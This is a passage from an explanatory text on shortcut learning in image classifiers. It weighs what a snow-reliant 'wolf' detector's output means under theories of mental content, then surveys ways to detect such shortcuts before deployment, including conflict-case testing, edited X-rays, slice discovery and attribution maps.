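Fodor's own theory ignores history and asks which causal links depend on others. Foxes in bad light cause the thought "dog" only because dogs cause it. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it if foxes didn't. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories gives, a symbol means X if three conditions hold:

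1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else causes the symbol, its doing so depends on Xs doing so, but not the reverse.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not a matter of which link came first.

If photographers took pictures of wolves only on grass, wolves would stop setting off a detector with a proxy profile, but snow would still set it off. If snow stopped setting it off, wolves on snow would stop too. The detector's response to wolves therefore depends on its response to snow, so its output "wolf" can't mean *wolf*.

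The output means *white texture in the image* rather than *snow*. Snow sets off the detector only because white texture does. If all snow looked deep blue, it would no longer set off the detector, but white texture still would. If white texture stopped setting off the detector, snow would stop too.

The history of the labels can't change this result, because Fodor's third condition excludes past dependence. He needed that condition for cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell only because food made them salivate. Without it, salivating at the bell would mean *food*. The condition also excludes the detector's history, in which snow came to control the output only because it appeared in pictures that people had labelled for their wolves.

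A detector that responds to either cue has no single fundamental link. In the earlier example with a low threshold, an engineer could set the weight on either wolves or snow to zero and the other cue would still set the detector off. Neither link depends on the other, so neither *wolf* nor *snow* satisfies the second condition. The disjunction might satisfy it, since it leaves few other causes to consider, but only if "wolves or snow scenes cause this output" counts as a law. If it doesn't, the output has no meaning on this theory. Near causes are a problem here too, so even the disjunction would probably refer to image patterns, *wolf-like shape or white texture*.

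One reply to the problem of near causes is that real perceivers recognise dogs by many sights and sounds, so no single pattern is fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the dog link may not be fundamental either. A particular look could keep causing the thought even if dogs stopped having that look, and the thought would then have no content. Direct interventions are another problem, because an electrode in the brain could cause the thought "dog" whether or not dogs do, and an engineer can set a network's internal state by hand. A defender could count only causes that arrive through the input, but would need to justify that restriction without relying on what the state means.

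### Content from correcting mistakes

Buckner bases a state's content on future learning rather than on the state's history. The content is the property that the state is most likely to come to track better in its environment through the system's own error correction, if the state changes at all.

For example, someone sees a plastic decoy, thinks "duck", and so expects it to quack and have feathers. When these expectations fail, the person gives more weight to quacking and less to shape, and so gets better at recognising ducks. Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty". Children reliably learn to tell cats from tigers, so her thought already meant *cat*, and was false of the tiger. Frogs keep snapping at pellets however often the pellets turn out not to be food, so they have no content of this kind, though they may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution.

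Like the frog, a classifier with frozen weights doesn't learn from its mistakes. It can label a thousand huskies "wolf" without changing, so its output has no forward-looking content. The output may still have a simpler content, such as *snow*, that tracks what the classifier can already tell apart.

Suppose instead that engineers collect the huskies the detector misclassified, label them correctly and retrain it. Buckner sets aside training with labels, because the person who supplies the right answer is already doing what a theory of content should explain. Here, the engineers detect the error by using their own concept of a wolf. The retraining therefore may not show that the output meant *wolf* all along, even if it makes the detector rely more and more on the animal. A better candidate would be a system that predicts what comes next in a video and corrects itself when it predicts a wolf's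 behaviour but the video shows a husky's.

Even for such a system, the direction of change is an empirical question. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified calculation, the target eventually overtakes the correlate if the system keeps meeting exceptions. But the linear model that Puli and colleagues trained memorised its exceptions and kept relying on the correlate. A system that learned this way would not be moving towards *wolf*. And if a system met wolves only on snow and huskies only off it, relying on snow would produce no errors for it to learn from.

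One advantage of Buckner's theory is that experiments can test its claims about content. Researchers had long disagreed about whether some animals represent what others *see* or only the direction of their gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they saw someone hide. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole and heard recordings of ravens behind it, they guarded the food as if another bird were watching, though they could see no bird and no gaze. The ravens had found a new cue for being seen, which is hard to explain if they represented only gaze. Not all sceptics accept this conclusion. A comparable test for a detector would be whether it could learn to use a new sign of wolves, such as their tracks, without anyone labelling the tracks.

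Shea objects to basing functions on the future because too many things could turn out to be useful, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Buckner counts only the most likely course of change and argues that a system detects errors by comparing present predictions with present inputs, so nothing has to act backwards in time. That answers the worry about causation, but we still need to know a lot about a system's environment to say which course is most likely.

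### Meaning that comes from people

The word on the screen gets its content directly from what people intend or believe, so none of these theories is needed to explain it. Shea calls such content "directly derivative". A database represents what its programmer means it to represent, and "wolf" means *wolf* because the detector's makers and users treat it that way. The output "wolf" for a husky on snow is therefore false, whatever caused it.

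Derived meaning can change without any change to the network. A ski resort could buy the snow detector, rename the output "snow" and use it to monitor the slopes. The symbol would then mean *snow*, and the same response to the same picture of a husky would be correct. Derived meaning is usually what matters to a ranger or a doctor, because it determines what they will believe when they read the output.

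But this kind of meaning can't explain how the network arrives at its output, and an internal state may represent something nobody has chosen a word for. So the label "wolf" can be false even though the state behind it correctly represents snow. Many disagreements about what a detector "really" detects may come from confusing what the label means with what the state represents.

### Information, usability and use

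Baker and colleagues sort the ways scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels, each suited to different questions, rather than trying to choose one theory.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. Their example is a brain region that responds to faces and, hypothetically, to electrical sockets that look like faces. At this level the region represents *faces or face-like objects*, so responding to a socket is not an error. Similarly, an either-cue detector represents *wolf or snow scene*. A pure snow detector represents snow, white texture and, where wolves tend to appear on snow, wolves.

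Level 2 adds that the information must be useful for some goal or in a format that the system could use. The response to the socket is a misrepresentation if the goal is to recognise other people, and so is the response to the husky if the goal is to find wolves. This level can't settle disagreements about what the goal is, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, so the ranger and the ski resort would get different answers.

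Level 3 requires that the state affect what the system does. This matters for networks like those that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, which had usable information about the birds but underused it. Baker and colleagues call it misuse when a state contains the right information but the rest of the system handles it wrongly. On that description, when a network misclassifies a waterbird against a land background, the mistake may lie in the last layer, while the earlier features represent the bird correctly.

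Knowing what a state does is not enough to determine its content. Researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain drives its snapping, but they still disagree about what that part represents.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

So far, each candidate content has been something we can name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns people can't see. An adversarial example is a picture with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong label. For example, the network may label a picture of a dog as a cat, even though people still see a dog.

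Ilyas and colleagues built a training set by changing each picture slightly so that a trained network would give it a randomly chosen label, and then using that label as if it were correct. Most of the pictures looked mislabelled to people. A new network trained only on this set still classified about 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. It couldn't have learned this from the visible objects, because they had no relation to the labels. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to predict the category of unaltered pictures. The researchers call such patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the picture can reverse what they predict.

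Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, asks whether these patterns belong to the objects or are artefacts of how networks process pictures. An artefact can still be informative. For example, lens flare comes from the camera, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was.

If a wolf detector relied on such a pattern, the theories would disagree much as they do about snow. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the output could still mean *wolf*, since the pattern helped only by occurring with wolves. On Fodor's, it would mean the pattern itself, though we have no word for it. People might also be wrong to call the pattern a shortcut. If it was a feature of the wolves themselves and still indicated them in new places, relying on it would be more like recognising an elephant by its skin than a wolf by the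 snow.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each theory implies about two detectors, one that responds only to snow and one that responds to a wolf or to snow. The entries assume that the labels are accurate and that the training photographs include a few exceptions to the pairing of wolves with snow. The third column shows how each theory classifies the snow-only detector's output when it labels a husky on snow "wolf".

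| Theory | "Wolf" from the snow-only detector means | Output for the husky | "Wolf" from the either-cue detector means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988), strict indication | snow or white texture | true | wolf or snow scene |
| Dretske (1988), loose indication | undecided between wolf, snow and white texture | undecided | undecided |
| Millikan | wolf | false | wolf |
| Neander | snow | true | wolf or snow scene |
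| Shea | wolf | false | wolf |
| Fodor | white texture | true | a disjunction of image patterns, or nothing |
| Buckner, frozen detector | no forward-looking content | neither | no forward-looking content |
| Buckner, self-correcting detector | wolf, if correction leads there | false, if so | wolf, if correction leads there |
| Derived meaning | wolf | false | wolf |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 1 | everything it carries information about | no error possible | wolf or snow scene, among others |
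| Baker and colleagues, Levels 2 and 3 | wolf, if the task is finding wolves | false for that task | wolf, if the task is finding wolves |

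## Finding shortcuts before deployment with new data and edited images

Whatever the output "wolf" means, someone who needs to find wolves will want to know, before relying on the detector, whether it uses snow. Developers usually check a detector on held-out pictures, which they collected along with the training set but did not train on. Snow appears with wolves just as often in those pictures, so a detector that uses snow does well on them too.

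### How many conflict cases a test needs

Suppose 5% of the pictures are conflict cases, so a random test set of 1,000 contains about 50. One detector misclassifies 2% of the ordinary pictures and no conflict cases. Another, which relies on the shortcut, misclassifies 30% of the conflict cases and no ordinary pictures. The first makes 19 mistakes and the second makes 15, so the detector with the shortcut has the higher accuracy, 98.5% against 98.1%.

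Counting the conflict cases separately reveals the difference, but 50 is a small sample. If a detector's true failure rate on such pictures were p, it would get all 50 right with probability (1 − p)^50, which drops to 5% when p is about 5.8%. So even if it gets all 50 right, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 6% of conflict cases. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

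| Conflict cases, all correct | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Random test needed if 5% are conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 400 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 |

Wolves on grass and huskies on snow need separate counts, since a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. With 25 of each, the bound for each kind is about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but 50 frames of one husky from one camera provide little more information than a single picture.

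Real tests can contain even fewer conflict cases. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) studied models that answer questions such as "is there a fork?" about a picture. A question is misleading when it asks about an absent object that the scene suggests. In 32 test sets with questions about randomly chosen objects, only about 2% of the questions were misleading. They ranked 18 models by their errors on these sets and by how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.15).

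### New sites and separate subgroups

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the correlation between the cue and the label is weaker at the new source. Winter photographs of wolves from another country would not expose the snow detector, just as new hospitals did not expose some of the COVID-19 shortcuts. Testers therefore need to choose a site where the suspected cue is correlated with something else, or with nothing.

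They also need to make the patients comparable, or a change in score may only reflect a different mix of ages or diseases. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, did this with PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They trained pneumonia detectors on one group of patients, such as men X-rayed on one make of machine, and tested them on another. They then dropped images from the second group until its proportions of pneumonia and of each age band matched the first group's. After matching and other restrictions, the test set for women on one make of machine had 910 images, 65 of them with pneumonia. Even a detector that caught all 65 could have a true miss rate of 4.5%.

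Subgroup reporting doesn't need data from a new site. Testers label each test picture for the suspected cue, calculate the error rate for every combination of cue and target, and report the worst one with its uncertainty. The labelling can be slow, as when a radiologist had to check X-rays for chest drains one by one. Testers also can't use this method to find cues that nobody recorded. Checking many subgroups raises the risk of false alarms. If testers compare 20 independent subgroups at the 5% significance level and none really differs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to.

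### Models that see only the suspected cue

Before testing the detector, developers can train a second, simple model on the suspected cue alone, such as the hospital's name or the background with the animal cut out, and test it on the ordinary held-out data. If this model does no better than guessing, the cue probably can't explain the detector's score. If it does well, the held-out test can't show that the detector has learned anything beyond the cue. The rule that sorted X-rays by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861, so a pneumonia network with an AUC of 0.87 on the same images would have been only slightly better.

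A cue-only model takes little effort to build, and testers can use its mistakes as a first list of conflict cases. For example, the pictures that a snow-only model gets wrong mostly show wolves off snow and huskies on snow, so testers can find these cases without labelling the ground in every photograph.

However, a high score shows only that a shortcut was available, since the detector may have learned the target anyway. A low score can also mislead, because a simple model may fail to detect a cue that a large network can. Cutting out the animal also leaves a hole roughly its size and shape, so a "background-only" model may partly be relying on the hole's outline.

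### Removing or swapping the cue

To find out what the detector itself uses, testers can edit the pictures, as researchers did when they swapped backgrounds and X-ray markers. The main difficulty is that editing also leaves seams, smudges and odd textures, and the detector may be reacting to those rather than to the changed cue.

Mohammad and Younis gave each edit a matched control to account for the smudges that editing leaves. They erased an object from a photograph, filled in the gap and left the rest of the scene unchanged, then asked the model whether the object was there. As the control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Because the smudges are the same for both questions, the difference between the two error rates measures how much the scene misleads the model, which they call the model's reliance on the cue. As a further check on two models, they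 made placebo edits, which changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

A model's predicted error in a new setting is its ordinary error plus its reliance multiplied by the share of misleading cases there. Suppose detector A has an ordinary error of 2% and a reliance of 40 points, while detector B has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 5 points. A is better if 2% of cases are misleading (2.8% against 5.1%), but B is much better if half are (7.5% against 22%). Their predicted errors are equal when about 8.6% of cases are misleading, so the choice depends on how common such cases are where the detector will be used.

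Reliance measured on edited pictures also predicted failures on unedited ones. Across the 18 models, it correlated at 0.78 with how often they reported absent objects in ordinary photographs. On a set of web images chosen to fool such models, the correlation across 30 models was 0.59, and a model's general tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor (0.70). Mohammad and Younis also used the formula to choose among models for new images from two collections. The chosen model's error was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when they chose by ordinary error. On a third collection, where nearly all the models answered the misleading questions well, the formula gave no clear improvement.

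A model's confidence is a poor warning sign. When the researchers pasted text onto a picture that said a visible object was not there, the models misled by the text still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures.

### RoentMod and edited X-rays

Erasing a fork is easy compared with adding a disease to a chest X-ray. *RoentMod* combines a public image-editing program with RoentGen, a generator that other researchers had trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. It works in four steps:

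1. An encoder compresses a real X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. The program adds random noise to the grid, which removes some of the detail but keeps most of the anatomy.
3. A network removes the noise in stages, guided by a written request such as "right upper lobe mass".
4. A decoder turns the grid back into an X-ray.

To check the results, the researchers edited each of 100 X-rays with no recorded disease eight times, requesting a different finding each time. Two readers who did not know the requests divided the 800 edited images between them and judged 93% realistic. For six of the findings, the readers saw the requested finding in 89 to 99% of the images. They saw emphysema in only 76% and small lung nodules in only 70%, so the researchers dropped those two.

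It is less certain that the rest of the patient's anatomy stayed the same. The researchers compared the edited X-rays with real ones taken after the same patients had developed the disease. The edited X-rays were more similar to the originals than the later ones were by one automatic measure, but less similar by another.

The researchers then used the edited X-rays to test four public models that each score many diseases. Adding one disease changed the models' scores for all the others. In Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. If the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness, a high pneumonia score may mean little more than that the patient is sick.

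But the editing tool often added unrequested findings along with the requested one. When the researchers asked for edema (fluid in the lungs), the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images, compared with 35 to 50% for each of the other requests. The researchers excluded images with unrequested findings only if those findings were not among the eight they were studying, so images with an unrequested enlarged heart stayed in. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart after the tool had added a lung mass was therefore sometimes right. This explanation works less well for hernia, whose score also rose, because the common unrequested findings were edema and enlarged hearts. The researchers add that the edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see. A placebo edit, in which the tool redraws the X-ray without adding a disease, would help to measure the effect of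 those changes.

### What retraining on edited X-rays gained

The same images can serve as training data. The researchers trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images. Neither model was trained on images from PadChest or CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

| Finding | NIH, real only → with edits | PadChest | CheXpert |
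|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.890 → 0.907 | 0.734 → 0.798 |
| Edema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.762 → 0.796 | 0.702 → 0.762 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.832 → 0.847 | 0.822 → 0.851 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.664 → 0.675 | 0.525 → 0.549 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.784 → 0.898 | not recorded |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.841 → 0.833 | 0.565 → 0.578 |

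The gains are about 4 to 14 points on NIH images and mostly smaller elsewhere. Some of the improvement may come from many more examples of rare findings rather than from less reliance on shortcuts. Models trained on much larger collections of real X-rays still did better on most findings at the outside hospitals.

When the researchers repeated the editing test, the new model's scores for other diseases mostly stopped rising. But each edited training image had a single requested disease, so the model learned the opposite shortcut and tended to score a disease too low when another was present.

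According to *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still labeled tubes and other devices as present after an editing program had erased them, probably because it had learned to associate devices with fluid around the lung. After retraining on edited images, it correctly labeled them as absent. It could have done so by detecting the devices themselves or by recognizing what an erased device looks like.

Two later papers propose ways to limit the editor's influence. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) confines each edit to a chosen region, so that adding a lung mass can't also enlarge the heart. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids image generators because a generated image may reflect what the generator learned about typical images rather than the classifier's decision rule. It instead builds the changes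 from an analysis of the classifier.

### Comparing edited tests with real ones

Stammel and colleagues tested whether edited X-rays predict how detectors perform on real ones. They trained a generator to redraw an X-ray as if it came from another make of machine or a patient of the other sex. They then compared each detector's change in performance on the redrawn images with its change on real images from the other group.

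When the machine changed, the predicted and actual changes in performance correlated at 0.93. The best of the usual tests, which alter properties such as brightness, contrast or sharpness, reached 0.30. In one direction, the detectors did better on the new machine, as predicted from the redrawn images. Mixing improvements with declines probably inflates the correlation, since telling a rise from a fall is easier than ranking detectors that all got worse. The rank correlation was 0.49. For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69, and the predictions from the redrawn images underestimated the drop in performance.

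Training the generator required images from the new machine, but not their diagnoses. The method therefore helps a hospital that has plenty of X-rays from a new machine but few labels. It can't predict the effect of a machine that nobody has used yet.

### Searching for failing subgroups without naming a cue

All these tests require someone to suspect the right cue. Slice discovery instead starts from the detector's mistakes and looks for groups of similar pictures on which the detector does unusually badly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines the goal as finding an attribute that comes with a much higher error rate among pictures with the same correct label. If the comparison mixed labels, any feature common in a difficult class would look like a cause of errors.

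*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes how the methods developed. GEORGE, from 2020, groups the pictures in each class by the similarity of the network's internal states. Spotlight, from 2022, looks for regions of those states where losses are high. Both return sets of pictures, and a person has to work out what the pictures in each set have in common. Domino, also from 2022, groups pictures using CLIP, which links images with text, so it can also suggest a description such as "dogs on snow". The description comes from CLIP, not the detector under test, so it may mention something that doesn't affect the detector's output.

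Another approach tags every picture and then compares error rates across tags. For systems that locate objects, *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with possible reasons for failure instead. A language model proposes the reasons, a vision-language model finds pictures that fit each one, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase on those pictures.

Slice discovery can only find failures that are in the data. On a test set without conflict cases, the snow detector makes no mistakes, so there is nothing to group. A group can also fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as blur. And when testers search many groups, some can have high error rates by chance. If a detector has an error rate of 5% everywhere and we divide 1,000 pictures into 50 groups of 20, there is about a 55% chance that at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Testers should therefore collect new pictures of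 the same kind as those in the failing group before they believe the result.

### Programs that propose and generate conflict cases

Image generators can supply the missing pictures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program in which a language model runs experiments on a detector. The model proposes a cue that the detector may rely on, generates or edits pictures with and without it, and records the detector's scores. It then tests its explanation by generating new pictures that should score high or low if the explanation is right. If the scores don't fit, it starts again, for up to ten rounds.

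The researchers tested SAIA on 130 detectors that they had built to depend on a known cue. When the dependence was strong, a language model acting as judge preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of simpler methods only about 60% of the time. SAIA also found apparent dependencies in models that had not been built to have them. CLIP gave higher scores for "teacher" when the background was a classroom, and YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving scenes, gave higher scores for pedestrians at a crosswalk. The detector would miss a pedestrian away from a crosswalk only if the lower score fell below its detection threshold.

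The most relevant result for disjunctive detectors comes from ten extra models with two cues each. Five gave a high score only when both cues were present, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach. The other five gave a high score when either cue was present. SAIA found both cues in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five. Li and colleagues think it stopped searching once it had found one cue that worked. Its own check probably didn't help, because pictures generated without the first cue would seldom happen to contain the second. Human testers could make the same mistake if they confirmed that a detector finds wolves on grass and never tried a husky on snow.

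The results are from a small sample. SAIA also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a current model might well do better. Li and colleagues found that SAIA did worse on cues that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. A language model has learned many of the same correlations as the detector, so it may not test for cues that go against them.

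### What US regulators ask of medical devices

US federal regulations already require some of these tests. For software meant to help doctors read medical images, the rule in the eCFR, an online edition of those regulations, requires test data with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", including groups defined by clinically relevant confounders. The rule for software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue has the same requirement. It also requires confidence intervals and results broken down by confounders such as disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. Neither rule sets a fixed number of cases.

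The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes broader advice for all medical devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers test on data from different sites than the training data and plan subgroup analyses in advance, covering patient characteristics, clinical site, imaging equipment and other confounders (Lenz, 2025, *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*). In October 2026 the FDA listed finishing the draft among its top priorities for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

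Breaking down results by site and scanner would have revealed the hospital shortcut in pneumonia detection, but reliance on surgical ink or chest drains would have shown up only if the manufacturer had thought to count them as confounders.

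## Finding shortcuts before deployment by inspecting the model

Developers can also examine how the detector computes its score without editing the pictures. The most familiar tool is the attribution map, which DeGrave and colleagues used on their COVID-19 detectors.

### How a map divides up a score

One common way to compute an attribution map is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). As Delzer and Bender describe it, LRP starts with the detector's score and works backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a share R and one of its inputs supplied z out of a total of Z, that input receives R × z/Z. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

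The detector described earlier adds 0.6 to its score for a wolf and 1 for snow, so a wolf on snow scores 1.6. LRP assigns 0.6 of this to the wolf unit and 1 to the snow unit, then divides each unit's share among the pixels that activated it.

Shares can also be negative. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark, which was usually bolder on smiling faces. In the map for one unsmiling face, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" but the bold watermark counted against it.

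### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

In the best-known example of a shortcut found with attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier labelled pictures "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner rather than the animal's shape. Many researchers call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

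Looking at a few maps may not expose such a classifier. On a picture without a tag, the classifier has to use something else, and the map may highlight the horse, so someone who saw only that map would think the classifier was sound.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which compares the maps for a large number of pictures:

1. The program computes a map for every picture and usually shrinks it.
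2. It measures the similarity of each pair of maps, for example as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. It keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours.
3. From this web of links, it calculates a few coordinates for each map, so that strongly linked maps end up close together.
4. It groups nearby maps, and a person looks at the pictures in each group to work out what they share.

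This procedure works well for finding a copyright tag. Maps that highlight the tag form a group because they all show the same bright corner, while maps that highlight horses vary with the animal's position and pose. A person who opens the tag group can then see the repeated corner. Delzer and Bender show a similar split for a network that learned to recognise handwritten zeros, half of which were red. The maps fell into two clusters, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

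### Where maps mislead

A cue that covers the whole picture is much harder to see on a map. Suppose snow fills ten times as many pixels as the wolf in the example above. Each snow pixel then gets about a sixth as much of the score as each wolf pixel, so the wolf looks brighter on the map even though the snow contributed more in total.

A pixel map also can't show which of two cues mattered if both affect the same pixels, as a colour cast and a background texture do. SpRAy can partly avoid this by using maps of a deeper layer, where the network may represent the two cues in separate units, but people can't read those maps directly. Cues that move are difficult too. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heart-monitor leads on chest X-rays, which are hard for attribution methods to locate consistently because they look different from one patient to the next.

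Even a map that marks the right place doesn't show what the detector found there. If it highlights a person's hair, the detector may be using the colour, the length or the style. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried to solve this problem for sound. They kept only the moments of a recording that most affected a classifier's output, asked six audio-language models to describe them, and had a language model look for recurring descriptions. The method exposed three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned, including using laughter to recognise applause. For the fourth, in which wind helped to predict birdsong, it produced only the description "continuous sound". It also described some applause as an explosion, so people still had to check the results by listening.

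Clearer maps aren't necessarily more useful. Delzer and Bender found that easily interpreted maps of faces sometimes gave poor SpRAy groups, while less clear maps of simple squares gave very good ones. The quality of the groups probably depended on whether the maps were consistent within a group and different between groups.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can find a cue that has no fixed place in the picture because it reads the detector's internal states instead of pixels. To build a probe for snow, developers run the detector on pictures with and without snow, record its internal states, and train a small model to tell the two sets of states apart. If the probe works on new pictures, the states carry information about snow.

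But the detector may not use that information. In the earlier example, refitting the last layer reduced the weight on snow from 1 to 0.1. The states feeding that layer did not change, so a probe would detect snow from them as accurately as before, even though snow now had a tenth of its earlier effect on the output.

Developers can better estimate what the detector uses by treating the probe's weights as a direction in the space of internal states and calculating how fast the output changes when a state moves slightly in that direction. In the example, this sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0.1. If most of the snowy pictures show wolves, the probe may partly learn to recognise wolves, which would make the direction inaccurate. Delzer and Bender therefore advise training the probe on pictures from a single class.

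### ShortKit-ML and agreement among detectors

Cajas and colleagues combined probes with many other tests in ShortKit-ML, a free software package for checking medical image models. Here a "detector" means one of these tests for shortcuts, not the model under examination. The package looks for cases in which

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where E is the model's internal state, A is an attribute such as the patient's sex, and Y is the correct diagnosis. The formula asks whether the state reveals anything about the attribute to someone who already knows the diagnosis. Without that condition, a good model could look suspicious just because the disease is more common in one sex.

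Because the measure is conditioned on the label, it cannot detect a shortcut that is perfectly correlated with the label. In the original wolf photographs, the label determines whether there is snow, so the measure is zero for every possible wolf detector, including one that uses only snow. Once there are conflict cases, the measure can be positive even for a detector that carries information about snow without using it. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of reliance or harm.

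Cajas and colleagues benchmarked 13 of the package's 20 detectors, the ones that need only the internal states. They ran 12 of these on artificial data and left out the other because it needs two attributes at once. Each artificial state was a list of random numbers, a few of which differed between two groups by a chosen amount. The null datasets had no difference between the groups.

Three detectors flagged every null dataset. One tests for a main direction of difference between the groups, one for a small set of numbers that is enough to identify the group, and one for a difference in how often each group gets a positive output. Cajas and colleagues then required at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree, which removed all the false alarms. Four detectors never flagged anything in these tests, so the rule in effect required four of the remaining five to agree.

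This made the rule less sensitive. When the groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations, only five detectors flagged the data, and the rule missed the shortcut. It caught differences of 0.5 or more. The margin against false alarms also shrank as the states grew longer. With 512 numbers per state, two more detectors flagged every null dataset, which brought the total to five.

The three unreliable detectors also inflated the results on real chest X-rays. The table shows how many detectors flagged each attribute, with and without those three. The ranges cover seven models for CheXpert and four for MIMIC-CXR, a second X-ray collection.

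| | All 13 detectors | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, CheXpert | 6–8 of 13 | 3–5 of 10 |
| Age and race, CheXpert | 6–7 of 13 | 3–4 of 10 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR | 5–6 of 13 | 2–3 of 10 |
| Age and race, MIMIC-CXR | 5 of 13 | 2 of 10 |

Probes detected sex in most of the models but race in none. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race in a more scattered way that a simple probe misses. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. For race in one of the MIMIC-CXR models, whose states have 768 dimensions, only two detectors remain after the adjustment, and one of those had flagged every null dataset at 512 dimensions.

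### Concepts that would correct a mistake

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, instead let the model's own states supply the candidates, and use the model's mistakes to choose among them. Their method needs a trained classifier and a set of pictures with ordinary class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other cues. For the class "wolf", it would work like this:

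1. Cut small patches from the pictures that the classifier labels "wolf" and record the internal state for each patch.
2. Break these states down into about ten recurring components, called concepts, that can only add to a state and never subtract from it. One might respond to snow and another to muzzles.
3. Take each wolf that the classifier missed and each husky that it called a wolf. Calculate how the internal state would have to change to make the right label more likely, and move the state in that direction.
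4. Record which concepts this change switches on or off.

A missed wolf on grass already has a muzzle, so the correction should mainly add the snow concept. For a husky on snow mistaken for a wolf, it should remove that concept. A concept's bias score is the average of how often the correction adds it to missed wolves and how often the correction removes it from false alarms. If snow were added to 80% of missed wolves and removed from 70% of false alarms, its score would be 0.75. The method returns a ranked list of concepts, each with the patches that activate it most.

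To check whether the classifier used the concepts that scored above 0.55, Vitry and colleagues removed those concepts from its internal states without retraining it. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random concepts.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Suspected concepts removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
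| Random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, the suspected concepts mostly matched the planted backgrounds, and an automatic labelling program described them with words such as "bamboo" and "wave". The hair-colour result is less certain, because the effect of removing random concepts varied widely between runs, and the concepts found there correlated only weakly with gender, the known cue. Both results are far below the 80 to 93% that other methods reach by retraining with labels for the cue. Part of the gap on Waterbirds may come from Vitry and colleagues' smaller network.

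The method did worse on coloured digits. Removing the suspected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from about 31% to 15% in one version of the test, perhaps because the network had mixed colour with shape. The method also falsely flagged one or two concepts, on average, in networks trained on digits whose colours predicted nothing, and removing those concepts made the networks worse.

Like slice discovery, the method also needs a test set on which the classifier makes mistakes.

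### Circuits in a vision transformer

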